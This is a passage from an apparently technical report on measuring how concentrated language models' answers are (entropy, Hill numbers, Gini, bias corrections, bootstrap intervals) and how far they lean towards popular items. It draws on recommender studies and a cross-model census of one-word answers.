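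The effective numbers belong to one family, called Hill numbers. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) gives the general formula as (Σ*p*^*q*)^(1/(1−*q*)), where a higher *q* puts more weight on common items. Setting *q* to 0 gives the number of distinct answers, and setting it to 2 gives the version based on squares. The formula is undefined at 1, but as *q* approaches 1 the result approaches the version based on entropy. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) explains that as *q* approaches infinity, only the most common item matters and the result approaches one divided by the modal share. As *q* goes from 0 to 1, 2 and infinity, Model A's effective number falls from 5 to 3.2, 2.4 and 1.7, while Model B's stays at 5. A steep fall means that a few answers dominate a longer list.

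The ranking of real models can also depend on the measure. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compared the words that several models used when they wrote as consumers. ChatGPT 5.1 and Mistral Medium 3.1 had higher entropy and lower Simpson concentration than Gemini 2.5, yet they used fewer words that occurred only once. Summed squares directly address the concern that many users receive the same answer, but a tester who worries that little-known items never appear needs coverage or an effective number with a low *q*.

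### The Gini coefficient and the items that never appear

The Gini coefficient comes from research on income inequality. It is 0 when every item receives the same number of mentions and approaches 1 when one item receives nearly all of them. To calculate it, sort the *n* items from the fewest mentions to the most, and let *x*ⱼ be the count of the item in position *j*. Then

*G* = Σ(2*j* − *n* − 1)*x*ⱼ ÷ (*n* × Σ*x*ⱼ).

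For Model A's five composers, the sorted counts are 5, 5, 10, 20 and 60, and their weights are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The weighted sum is 250, and dividing it by 5 × 100 gives 0.50. Model B's equal counts give 0, which looks like perfect equality.

But neither model mentioned the other 45 composers in the catalogue. Including them as zeros raises the Gini coefficient to 0.95 for A and 0.90 for B. There is a shortcut for calculating this. If a model names *k* of *n* items, the catalogue value is 1 − (*k*/*n*)(1 − the named-only value). For A, that is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

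Leaving out the zeros can reverse a comparison. Model C names 36 more composers than A, but its named-only Gini is higher (0.58 against 0.50) because the extra composers have only one mention each. Over the whole catalogue, C has a Gini of 0.65 and A has 0.95, which is a more sensible order because C names more composers. A model that always answers Mozart has a named-only Gini of 0, since the calculation includes only one composer, but its catalogue Gini is 0.98.

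Both versions are in use. Rampisela and colleagues include items that the system never recommends, while *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) calculates the Gini coefficient over only the brands that appear. That study also divides entropy by the logarithm of the number of brands that appear, which causes the same problem. On that scale Model B scores 1.0, the maximum, as would a model that split its answers evenly between two composers. Such figures may help identify which system wrote an answer, the study's main purpose, but they don't measure how much of a market the system leaves out.

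Even with the zeros included, the same Gini coefficient can describe very different distributions. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) gives an example with ten brands, where one gets 70% of recommendations and the other nine share the rest equally. The Gini coefficient is 0.60, and two users get the same brand half the time. If instead four brands had 25% each and six had none, the Gini coefficient would still be 0.60, but two users would get the same brand only a quarter of the time.

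The range of possible Gini coefficients also varies. If a model lists the same ten composers every time from a catalogue of 50, the coefficient is only 0.80, because each list must name ten different composers. With 100 single answers and a catalogue of 2,000, the coefficient is at least 0.95, even if every answer is different. Rampisela and colleagues therefore rescale each score using the least and most equal results possible for that number of answers and catalogue size.

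### A news recommender that lost four fifths of its titles

*Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (Ishihara, 2026) gives a real example of a concentration score hiding a large loss of variety. Ishihara trained Llama 3 8B on about 20 million browsing sessions from the Japanese news service Nikkei Online to write the title of the article a reader would open next. He gave the model 193,815 different titles and took its most probable continuation for each. For comparison, he took the article that readers had most often opened after each title.

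| Measure | Readers' most common next articles | Model's titles |
|---|---|---|
| Gini-based concentration | 0.9003 | 0.9072 |
| Distinct titles | 101,026 | 20,689 |
| Entropy | 9.147 | 7.169 |

The concentration value rose by less than 1%, although the number of distinct titles fell by 80%. If the measure works like an ordinary Gini coefficient over the titles in each column, it leaves out the titles that disappeared. Treating the readers' 101,026 titles as the catalogue would raise the model's value to about 0.98.

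Entropy shows the loss more clearly. It fell by 1.978, which means the effective number of titles shrank by a factor of about four if the logarithms are base 2, or about seven if they are natural. A report that gives entropy should state the base or give the effective number, which does not depend on the base.

Ishihara also trained a version on sessions in which no target title occurred twice. The number of distinct titles nearly doubled, to 39,479, but entropy rose only from 7.169 to 7.222, so most of the additional titles must have been rare. The titles also became more alike in meaning, and correct predictions fell from 2,461 to 81. This version was trained on only about a hundredth of the original data, so removing the repeats may not be what caused the changes. Still, the experiment shows why a tester shouldn't judge an attempt to widen the answers by the number of distinct titles alone.

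### The superstar study

In *One world, one opinion?*, an early study of how concentrated answers about people are, Goethals and Rhue (2024) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B for the greatest, most famous, most important, most influential or most impactful person in fifteen fields. They asked each model every question five times in each of ten languages, for a total of 11,250 runs. GPT-4o translated the questions and answers, and a program extracted the names. Alan Turing appeared in 723 of the 750 answers about computer scientists (96.4%), and Adam Smith in 96.3% of those about economists. In every field, at least one person appeared in more than two thirds of the answers.

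These percentages are the share of answers that include each person, not modal shares. The answers named 5.8 people on average, so several people can each appear in most of them. Among composers, Mozart was in 86.5% of answers, Beethoven in 82.3% and Bach in 77.9%. Answers about computer scientists contained about 4.65 names each, so Turing made up about 21% of the names in those answers. Both figures are useful, but entropy and summed squares need shares of names, which add up to one. List length is also a poor guide to overall variety. Claude named 8.6 people per answer and Llama only 3.8, yet Llama produced more distinct people, 1,386 against 1,023.

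Goethals and Rhue report Gini coefficients above 0.70 in every field and interpret them as very unequal recognition. They calculated the coefficients only over people the models named, so part of the inequality comes from the long tail of people with one or two mentions, as with Model C. The 96.4% is stronger evidence. The extraction also made mistakes, such as counting "Tim Berners" and "Lee" as two of the ten most frequent computer scientists. The results show strong concentration, but they don't establish popularity bias, because one of the questions asked for the most famous person and the study had no human answers for comparison.

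### Correcting for small samples

Small samples tend to overstate concentration because they miss rare answers. Summing the squared shares counts each answer as a match with itself. Calculating the fraction of pairs of different runs that agree removes this bias exactly. If an item occurs *c* times in *n* runs, that fraction is Σ*c*(*c* − 1) ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)]. Suppose that Model A's true probabilities are 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%. Over many samples of ten runs, the sum of squared shares would average 0.47, while the fraction of matching pairs would average the correct 0.415.

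Entropy is harder to correct for bias, because no estimator of it is unbiased in general (McCabe and Huang, 2026, *SENECA*). Most corrections start from the chance that the next answer will be new. The Good–Turing formula estimates this chance as the number of answers seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. The estimate is 40% for Model C, which has 40 such answers in 100 runs, and zero for Model A, which has none.

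The Chao–Shen estimator first uses this chance to shrink all the observed shares, which makes room for unseen answers. It then divides each item's contribution to entropy by the probability that an item with that share would appear in the sample, so that the rare items that did appear also account for similar ones that didn't. Suppose ten runs of Model A give Mozart six times, Bach twice, and Beethoven and Chopin once each. Two of the ten runs gave an answer that appeared only once, so the estimated chance of a new answer is 20%. The correction raises the effective number from 3.0 to 4.1, which overshoots the true value of 3.2.

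McCabe and Huang found the same trade-off in simulations with ten draws each, where the least biased estimators tended to vary the most from sample to sample. Corrections helped greatly when there were many possible answers. With more than ten equally common answers, the typical error in entropy fell from 1.39 without correction to 0.73 with Chao–Shen and 0.49 with their own method, SENECA. With ten or fewer possible answers, the errors were 0.33, 0.26 and 0.25.

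The bias also affects estimates for language models' answers to ordinary questions. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates from ten replies with a benchmark that used 100 replies and the models' own probabilities. The uncorrected estimates were too low on average. On a set of questions with up to 722 acceptable kinds of answer, the paper's correction reduced the mean squared error for Mistral 7B from 1.71 to 0.71. None of these formulas can help when every reply is the same. If all eight replies are "oak", the estimated entropy is zero with or without correction, and only more runs can show whether the model occasionally answers "maple".

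Richness, the total number of different answers that a model could give, is harder still to estimate. Moss and colleagues use a formula called Chao1, which adds *f*₁² ÷ 2*f*₂ to the number of different items observed, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of items seen exactly once and exactly twice. The sample of ten answers from Model A contains four composers, two seen once and one seen twice, so the estimate is 4 + 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 6, but the true number is 5. If the tester failed to merge one misspelt Mozart, the estimate would rise to 9.5, so cleaning matters even more for these estimates than for a plain count.

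Chao1 gives a lower bound, and only for the population that the sample represents. Moss and colleagues estimated 32,989 composers from the ten largest institutions in RISM but 78,432 from all 2,933, because smaller libraries hold works by composers who are missing from the large ones. Answers can also vary with the prompt. The models Goethals and Rhue tested named 520 different people in English and 918 in Urdu, so an estimate from English prompts would probably miss many names that the same models can produce.

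### Margins of error

The tester should calculate concentration separately for each question and then average the results, since oak and Mozart are answers to different questions. The margin of error for that average should include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. "Name a composer" and "Name a classical composer" are likely to give similar results, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that treating related questions as independent can make the margin too narrow.

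A bootstrap handles this by resampling the questions. For a test with 96 questions, the program draws 96 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers to each question it draws. It recalculates the average, repeats this many times, and reports the range that contains, say, the middle 90% of results. Parikh resampled 2,000 times for each model in the census. The program should draw closely related questions as a group. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) uses the same approach for correlations, which have no simple formula for the margin of error when the data come in related groups.

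Resampling related items one at a time can noticeably overstate precision. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares models' research proposals, had 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling whole groups gave intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons, although the ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 repetitions. Few tests that ask models for examples have that many groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual normal-distribution formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points. The bootstrap is also unreliable when a test has just five or ten questions, because it can only resample those questions.

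Resampling the individual answers to a question would be a mistake for measures that depend on rare items. An answer that occurs once in 100 runs has a 37% chance of being absent from a resample, so a resample would include only about 26 of Model C's 41 composers. The resulting interval might not contain the 41 that the tester observed.

### When the answer is a longer text

If a long reply recommends a composer, the tester can extract the name and use all the measures above. Jokes, stories and advice often contain no such item, so the tester has to decide which replies count as the same, for example by grouping them by meaning. McCabe and colleagues put two replies in the same class if a language model trained to detect implication classifies each as implying the other. The classes then replace composers in every formula.

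The right labels depend on the task, and *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) criticises the common practice of applying one idea of diversity to every task. Two versions of the coffee-mug joke might fail a test of mutual implication because one is set in an office and the other in a kitchen, but someone who wants a new joke would still count them as the same. Checking a sample of the labels by hand, with the user's purpose in mind, is worthwhile.

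The other option is to measure the distance between sentence embeddings, usually as one minus the cosine similarity, and average it over pairs of replies. This suits texts that differ by degree and don't fall into natural classes. But an average distance doesn't show which answer is most common or how many distinct answers there are, and researchers disagree about how similar two embeddings must be for the replies to count as alike.

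Length and format can distort these measures. In a pilot for the census, Parikh found that ernie-4.5 had by far the most unusual free-form answers according to an embedding measure, but the difference came from its wordiness and formatting. When limited to one word, ernie-4.5 was more conventional than most models and gave only answers that at least one other model also gave.

Measures based on words have a related problem, because longer texts reuse more of their vocabulary. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) notes that post-training tends to lengthen replies, so these measures can exaggerate how much variety post-training removes. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) selected pairs of short stories with an existing method that rewards diversity and ignores length, and found that the supposedly more diverse story was 50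 words shorter on average. Their own method accepts only pairs within five words of each other, which reduced the average gap to about one word.

Some evidence suggests that length matters less for embeddings. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found no systematic relation between length and embedding diversity across 15 tasks. Replies to one set of mathematics problems and replies to questions about common misconceptions had similar average lengths (137 and 142 words), but the replies about misconceptions were twice as diverse. The tasks also differ in subject, however, so this is weak evidence about two models that answer the same question at different lengths.

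Schaeffer and colleagues' test is more relevant to that case because they reworded prompts on the same topics. All five rewordings increased variety, including one that tripled the length of the replies, so shorter replies can't explain the whole gain. But the gains tended to be larger where replies were shorter, with a correlation of −0.43 for variety within a model, so brevity may have contributed. A tester who compares free text should ask every model for the same length, remove headings and bullet points before measuring diversity, and report the lengths with the scores.

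## Measuring how far the answers lean towards well-known items

Concentration measures depend only on the size of each share, not on which item it belongs to, so they can't show whether a model favours famous items. Suppose the Wikipedia articles on five composers receive 1,000,000, 300,000, 100,000, 30,000 and 10,000 views a month, and a model splits its answers among them in shares of 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%. The modal share, entropy and Gini coefficient are the same whether the shares follow the order of the page views, so that most users get the best-known composer, or run in the opposite order, so that most get the least known one.

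To tell the two cases apart, a tester can average the base-10 logarithm of the named composer's page views over all the answers. The logarithms for the five composers are 6, 5.48, 5, 4.48 and 4, so an even spread of answers has a mean of 4.99. When the model names the most viewed composer most often, the mean is 5.62, or 0.63 above the even spread. When the order is reversed, it is 4.37, or 0.62 below. Since 10 to the power of 0.63 is about 4.3, a typical answer in the first case has about four times the page views of a typical answer from an even spread.

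### The usual scores

| Score | Most viewed named most | Opposite order | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log₁₀ page views | 5.62 | 4.37 | 4.99 |
| Share of answers from the most popular fifth | 60% | 5% | 20% |
| Rank correlation of page views with naming rate | 0.97 | −0.97 | Undefined |
| Mean page views, without logarithms | 672,000 | 87,000 | 288,000 |
| Effective number (squares) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 |

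The mean log popularity measures the size of the lean only relative to a reference. If the reference is an even spread, the result depends on how many obscure items the tester lists, as with the trees, and here even the sign of the difference can change. Adding five composers with 1,000 views each to the catalogue would lower the mean for an even spread to 4.00. The model that mostly names the least viewed of the original five would then score 0.37 above the reference instead of 0.62 below it, with the same answers. Human answers are a more stable reference. If people's answers averaged 5.38, the first model would be 0.24 above them, so its typical answer would have about 1.7 times as many page views as theirs.

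The share from the most popular fifth is easier to explain to a general reader, but it can't detect differences within that fifth. In a catalogue of 2,000 composers, a model that always answers Mozart and one that spreads its answers evenly over the top 400 both score 100%. The cut-off also varies between studies. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on film and book recommendations, counts the top 20% of items as the head and everything at or below the median as the tail. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, instead report how often a model picks from the more popular half of the options in a multiple-choice question. A score of 50% would be neutral on that measure but would show a strong lean on a top-fifth measure.

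Rank correlation shows the direction of the lean but little about its size. A model with shares of 21%, 20.5%, 20%, 19.5% and 19%, in order of page views, gets a correlation of 1, although its mean log popularity is only 0.025 above the even spread. The much more lopsided model in the table gets 0.97 because two of its composers tie. As with the Gini coefficient, the calculation needs to include the items the model never names, because if a model names only ten famous composers out of 2,000, the correlation within those ten could easily be zero.

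### The log popularity difference

Lichtenberg and colleagues proposed a version of the log score for recommender systems, where each user's history provides the reference. If *R* is the set of recommended items, *U* is the set of items in the user's history and φ(*a*) is the popularity of item *a*, the log popularity difference is

(1/|*R*|) Σ log φ(*a*) over *R* − (1/|*U*|) Σ log φ(*a*) over *U*.

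A positive result means the recommendations are more popular than what the user usually watches. For a request with no history, the tester can replace the second term with the average for human answers or for an even spread, as in the five-composer example.

The score was designed to meet five requirements. It should stabilize as data accumulates, equal zero when recommendations and history are equally popular, and change sign when the two are swapped. It should also respond more to a given change in page views for an obscure item than for a famous one, and it should always rise when a recommended item becomes more popular.

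The score uses logarithms to meet two of these requirements, stable results and greater sensitivity to obscure items. Without logarithms, a few famous items can dominate the average. In the table's opposite-order case, the most viewed composer gets only 5% of the answers but contributes 50,000 of the mean of 87,000 page views. Real popularity data can be even more skewed. The distribution that best fit the film ratings used by Lichtenberg and colleagues has no finite mean, and the running average of raw popularity jumped when the most popular film entered the data. Averaging the logarithms avoids this problem.

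Popularity lift, which divides the gap in raw popularity by the average popularity of the user's history, is not symmetrical. If recommendations are twice as popular as the history, the lift is 100%, but if the history is twice as popular, the lift is −50%. The log difference has the same magnitude in both cases. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) points out that popularity lift also has a weakness when applied to music, because it counts each item in the history once, however often the user played it. A listener who has played Mozart 90 times and nine obscure composers once each would appear to have obscure tastes. Weighting each composer by the number of plays fixes this, and the log difference needs the same correction.

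Some studies instead calculate a Gini coefficient or a sum of squares from the popularity of the recommended items. These measure how unequally popular the items are, so ten equally famous blockbusters get the same score as ten equally obscure films. In experiments by Lichtenberg and colleagues, these scores were negatively correlated with scores based on average popularity. A study that relied on them could rank the systems in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

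### Choosing a measure of popularity

All of these scores need a numerical proxy for how well known each item is. Wikipedia page views are the most common choice for people, places and creative works because they are free and cover many subjects. They also agree fairly well with signals of models' own familiarity with a name. Abdallah and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.70 between the two across 22 models.

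Page views rise when a person dies or a place is in the news, so the tester should average them over several years and exclude views from after the model's training data ends. Views of the English edition may understate the fame of a composer whom people mostly read about in Polish. Many minor composers have no article and therefore no views, and the tester needs a rule for them because zero has no logarithm.

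Citations are a natural measure of how well known a scientific paper is. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) compared them with Google hits and with how often papers appeared in two large collections of training text, using a sample of 6,048 papers. Both alternatives tended to rise with citations but were unreliable for individual papers. A search for "Is this tragic or comic" by H. White returned 49.3 million hits, although the paper had no citations, because its short title matched unrelated pages. The counts in training text changed with capitalisation and punctuation, and averaged close to zero for papers with at most four citations.

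Citation counts also have limits as a measure of how well known something is. Of the 1.92 million papers that Zhong and colleagues collected, 37% had between zero and two citations, so citation counts are barely useful for ranking the least known third. Citation conventions also differ by field, with an average of 45 citations in biology and 25 in mathematics. A tester who asks for "a scientist" and scores the answers by citations would partly be measuring how often the model names biologists.

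Sales figures are a suitable measure of popularity for products, but they count purchases rather than recognition. Many more people can name Ferrari than will ever buy one of its cars. A survey of which brands people recognise would be a better way to test the complaint that chatbots only mention household names.

Counting an item's name in a model's training text comes closest to measuring how often the item came up in training, but most developers don't publish that text. A simple count can also include the wrong meaning. For example, a count of "rose" would include reports that prices rose. Counting only passages that also contain "flower" would reduce this problem. *LMEnt* (2025) used a similar approach for factual questions and found that the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer tracked models' performance better than page views did.

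Combining several measures can smooth out the faults of each, but it makes the result harder to interpret. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines page views, links, connections in a knowledge graph and the length of the Wikipedia article. It also weights types of entity by how well models answer questions about them. This weighting suits the benchmark's purpose of estimating how hard a question is, but it would make a test of popularity bias circular, because the models' own behaviour would help define which items count as popular.

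The choice of measure matters because different measures of popularity agree only loosely. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), the rank correlation between an entity's page views and its frequency in 200,000 Wikipedia articles was 0.351. The correlation between page views and the number of facts that point to the entity in a knowledge graph was 0.235. A conclusion that depends on small differences in popularity should hold under at least two measures.

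### How page views compare with training text

In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) compared page views with a complete training corpus. They used the OLMo models, whose developers publish all the training text, and indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of it. They took 5,000 entities from Wikidata for each of five types: people, places, organisations, works of art and products. After counting how often each entity's name and unambiguous aliases occurred in the corpus, they kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent of each type, 2,000 in total.

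They also tested whether the models could judge popularity. The models gave each entity a score from 0 to 1,000, and in a separate test chose the more popular of two entities. A statistical model then turned the pairwise choices into a ranking. The table shows how well page views and the larger model's judgments (32 billion parameters) matched the counts in the training text, using rank correlations averaged over the five types.

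| Compared with counts in training text | All 2,000 entities | Rarest 200 of each type | Most frequent 200 of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Model's direct scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Model's pairwise choices | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The overall correlation for page views, 0.755, shows that they are good at separating well-known entities from obscure ones, but it is weak evidence that they can rank entities of similar fame. The sample leaves out the middle 4,600 entities of each type, and the correlation would already be 0.75 if page views placed every frequent entity above every rare one but ordered each group at random.

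Among the rare entities, page views are almost uncorrelated with training counts (0.003 for people and −0.022 for places). Mozafari and colleagues conclude that page views become unreliable in the long tail. Noise in the training counts may also contribute, since a count of a few mentions is noisy, and correlations tend to shrink when all the items are similarly obscure. The model's pairwise choices still correlate with the counts at 0.308, so the counts must contain some real information.

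This means that a tester can use page views to distinguish Mozart from a forgotten court composer, but probably not to determine which of two forgotten court composers is better known. The problem particularly affects the log score, which treats a rise from 10 views to 100 as equal to one from 100,000 to 1,000,000. Lichtenberg and colleagues wanted this sensitivity to obscure items, but it becomes a drawback when the data on those items is poor. One remedy is to set a floor, for example by treating every composer who has fewer than 1,000 monthly views, or no article at all, as having exactly 1,000. The tester can then repeat the calculation with a different floor to see whether the conclusion changes.

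Mozafari and colleagues also claim that models' judgments match training counts more closely than they match page views. Their table gives the correlation of training counts with the model's choices (0.795) and with page views (0.755). Testing the claim directly would also require the correlation between the model's choices and page views.

These results also don't show which examples the models would give. The prompts asked which of two entities was more popular, and a model can answer that correctly but still name the less popular one when asked for an example. In Parikh's census, models almost never named the United States when asked for a country, though they would surely identify it as famous. To measure how popularity relates to the examples models give, a tester has to ask for examples and record them.

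### Why recommendation studies disagree

Studies of film, music and book recommendations provide much of the evidence on popularity bias in language models, and their conclusions appear to conflict. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf models often have less popularity bias than traditional recommenders, but that language models may also amplify it. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the task, the catalogue and the baseline.

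Lichtenberg and colleagues gave each model a user's viewing history and asked it to recommend ten films. The log popularity differences were 0.38 for Claude 2.1, 0.39 for GPT-4, 0.57 for Claude Instant and 0.68 for GPT-3.5. Two conventional recommenders, which match users with similar tastes or films with similar audiences, scored 0.63 and 0.96. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-4's films were about 1.5 times as popular as those in the user's history, compared with 1.9 and 2.6 times for the conventional systems. GPT-4 was therefore less biased than both conventional systems, though all the systems leaned towards popular films. It was also much less accurate. Its ten films included one from the held-back part of the user's history for 8% of users, compared with 41% for the better conventional system.

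Other studies have models rank a list of candidates, which is a different task. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, had Llama 3.3 70B rank ten films drawn from the most popular 20%, the middle or the least popular 50%. They found that the rankings were about equally stable under reordering in each group, and suggest that popularity may not be a main driver of the model's behaviour. But when all ten candidates come from the same group, the model has little opportunity to favour famous films over obscure ones. The result shows that popularity has little effect on the model's sensitivity to list order, which is separate from popularity bias.

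Hu (2025), in *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation*, also used a test with fixed candidates but reached the opposite conclusion. Less popular films made up 40.0% of the models' wrong predictions but only 15.4% of the correct ones. For Amazon products, the shares were much closer, at 44.5% and 38.6%. The models predicted better when popular items were involved, but this doesn't show that they choose popular items too often, since popular films may be easier to predict.

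The popularity gap also depends on the model's role in the system. *EchoTrace* (2026) tested two systems in which a language model writes data for a conventional recommender, and both increased the gap on all three datasets. A third system, in which the model makes the recommendations itself, kept the gap the same or slightly reduced it. Models may also favour popular items more strongly after fine-tuning on recommendation data, according to earlier work reviewed in *LBR* (2026). *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) offers the plausible explanation that a tuned model can absorb the popularity patterns in users' past choices, while an untuned one relies on associations from pretraining.

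The catalogue determines which answers the study can score. In *EchoTrace*, between 4% and 13% of the third system's recommendations did not exist, which may have made its output look more varied. Conversely, if a tester discards a real but obscure film because it is missing from the dataset, the remaining recommendations look more mainstream. In the study by Lichtenberg and colleagues, between 0.6 and 1.4 of every ten recommendations had no valid match, some because they were outside the catalogue and others because the user had already seen the film.

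Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2025) show the effect of the baseline most clearly in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*. They gave ChatGPT the histories of users from three datasets and compared its top ten recommendations with those of a dozen other systems. The table shows the average number of user interactions per recommended item in the training data, so higher figures mean more popular recommendations. RP³β uses patterns in users' behaviour, and AttributeItemKNN matches items by features such as genre.

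| System | Books | Music | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most popular items | 138 | 348 | 182 |
| RP³β | 44 | 153 | 100 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 40 | 102 | 96 |
| AttributeItemKNN | 7 | 88 | 24 |
| Random items | 6 | 32 | 22 |

On all three datasets, ChatGPT-4 recommended less popular items than RP³β but more popular ones than AttributeItemKNN, so whether it leans more or less towards popular items depends on the baseline. The baselines' accuracy helps to decide which comparison is more useful. AttributeItemKNN was less accurate than ChatGPT-4 on every dataset, and it performed so poorly on films that its obscure recommendations there have little value. RP³β was more accurate than ChatGPT-4 on music and films, which makes it the more useful comparison for those two datasets.

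A language model could be less biased than a conventional recommender and still lean heavily towards hits, because conventional recommenders can be strongly biased themselves. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) examined a music recommender that suggested common songs even more often than their frequency in the training data would justify, while many rare songs were never suggested.

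The chat models in these two comparisons date from about 2023, and newer models may behave differently. The models tested may also have been trained on the test data. Di Palma and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 had memorised about 81% of MovieLens-1M, a dataset closely related to the one they used for films. A dataset released after a model's training would give a cleaner test.

Unlike with a request such as "Name a composer", the models in these studies can also see the user's tastes. A history full of obscure films makes a model more likely to recommend others. Among users with ten or fewer interactions, Di Palma and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4's film recommendations averaged 103 interactions and RP³β's averaged 65, the reverse of their order in the table. Judging from the reported fractions, that group contained only 13 users, and the order did not reverse for books or music.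 Still, the result suggests that a model that recommends obscure films to a film enthusiast may not name obscure ones to a stranger.

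## Comparing models with people and with one another

A request such as "Name a composer" comes with no viewing history to compare the answers with, so a tester who wants a baseline has to collect answers from people or other models. Using other models costs less and shows how closely a model's answers match those of its competitors. Many people also think of Mozart first, so only a comparison with people can show whether models are unusually repetitive.

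### How the census scores a model

In the one-word census, Parikh scored each model by its leave-one-out surprisal, which is how improbable its answers are among the answers of all the other models. To score a model on trees, the program sets that model's eight answers aside and pools the rest, up to 832 answers from 104 models. If an answer occurs *c* times in a pool of *N* answers, its surprisal is

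−log₂[(*c* + 1) ÷ (*N* + *V*)],

where *V* is the number of different answers that the model and the pool gave between them. Without the added 1, an answer that no other model gave would have a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal.

Suppose the pool contains 790 answers of oak, 20 of maple and 22 spread over eight other trees. The model gave oak six times, maple once and hornbeam once. No other model gave hornbeam, so it adds an eleventh tree to the ten in the pool, and *V* is 11.

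| Answer | Times in the pool | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Oak | 790 | 0.09 bits |
| Maple | 20 | 5.3 bits |
| Hornbeam | 0 | 9.7 bits |

The model's average for trees is 1.95 bits, and its overall score is the average over its valid answers in all 96 categories. One hornbeam adds as much to the total as about a hundred oaks, so a few rare answers can raise a score a lot.

Leaving out the model's own answers matters most for models that give unusual answers. If a model said hornbeam in all eight runs and its answers stayed in the pool, models would appear to give hornbeam 1% of the time, and its surprisal would be 6.6 bits instead of 9.7.

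A model that always gave the most common answer would get the lowest possible score. That score is roughly 0.7 bits or a little more, not zero, because the most common answer makes up only 63% of replies in the average category.

### Shared first and second choices

Of the 28 categories in which one answer made up at least 80% of replies, some were even more uniform than trees, such as deserts (99% Sahara) and minerals (98% quartz). In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of replies. When Parikh let the models pick any word, they chose *serendipity* in 372 of 816 answers and the next most common word, *apple*, in 44.

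The leading answer averaged 64% of replies among the 87 models from major American, Chinese and enterprise labs, compared with 56% among the other 18. Small or eccentric models are therefore not responsible for the concentration of replies on one answer.

When models don't give the most common answer, they tend to give the same alternative. Tesla made up 95% of the inventors other than Edison, mustard 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and mango 77% of the fruits other than apple. Such percentages can be based on very few answers. If the most common answer makes up 95% of 840 replies, only 42 remain, and six models that repeat themselves could have given them all. The mango figure is more reliable because apple made up only 83% of the fruit answers, leaving about 140 others, of which about 108 were mango. Each model answered eight times, so at least 14 models must have said mango.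 Someone who gets apple from one chatbot and tries another will probably get apple again, and if not, probably mango.

### Which models differ from the rest

Scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, with Hermes 4 70B second highest at 3.68. Errors explain only part of Phi-4's lead. While 32% of Phi-4's answers were unique to it, Parikh checked 22 of these by hand and found that 15 were valid, including pectolite and chrysanthemum. Twenty-seven models gave no unique answers.

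Mainstream assistants score near the bottom of the scale. The 53 models from leading US labs averaged 1.54 bits, and the 27 from Chinese labs averaged 1.59. Small open models averaged 2.33, and models tuned by communities or given a persona by their developers averaged 2.50.

A high score can mean that a model has unusual favourites or that its answers vary a lot from run to run. These are hard to separate because scores correlate at 0.85 with the number of different answers per run. Parikh therefore also scored only each model's most frequent answer in each category. WizardLM-2's score fell from 3.04 bits to 1.95, while Claude Fable 5's hardly changed, from 1.76 to 1.81. WizardLM-2's originality comes mostly from variation between runs, so its users see different answers. Nearly all users of Claude Fable 5 see the same answer, though it is less common than the ones other chatbots give.

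The data are too limited to show that any particular pair of models is similar. None of the 5,460 possible pairs stood out after adjusting for how often each model gives something other than the leading answer and how rare its alternatives are. When Parikh pools the pairs, however, models do tend to resemble others in their family. For 56 of the 93 models with relatives in the census, the most similar model was a relative, compared with 43 expected by chance.

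### Newer releases

People often say that chatbots are becoming more alike. The census supports this for some developers and not for others.

| Developer's models | Early release | Later releases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5, 2.06 bits | GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.24 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro, 2.11 | 3.6 Flash, 1.13; 3.8 Flash, 1.20 |
| Grok | 4.20, 1.82 | 4.5, 1.17; 4.7, 1.20 |
| Qwen | 2.5 72B, 1.98 | Between 1.20 and 1.57 |
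| Claude | 3 Haiku, 2.29 | Opus 4.5, 1.00; Sonnet 5.5, 1.98 |
| DeepSeek | V3-0324, 1.61 | V3.2, 3.23; V4 Pro, 1.81 |

Across the six developers, later releases tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and surprisal. But some of these comparisons were between a large early model and a small later one, as with Gemini. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and large with large, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance.

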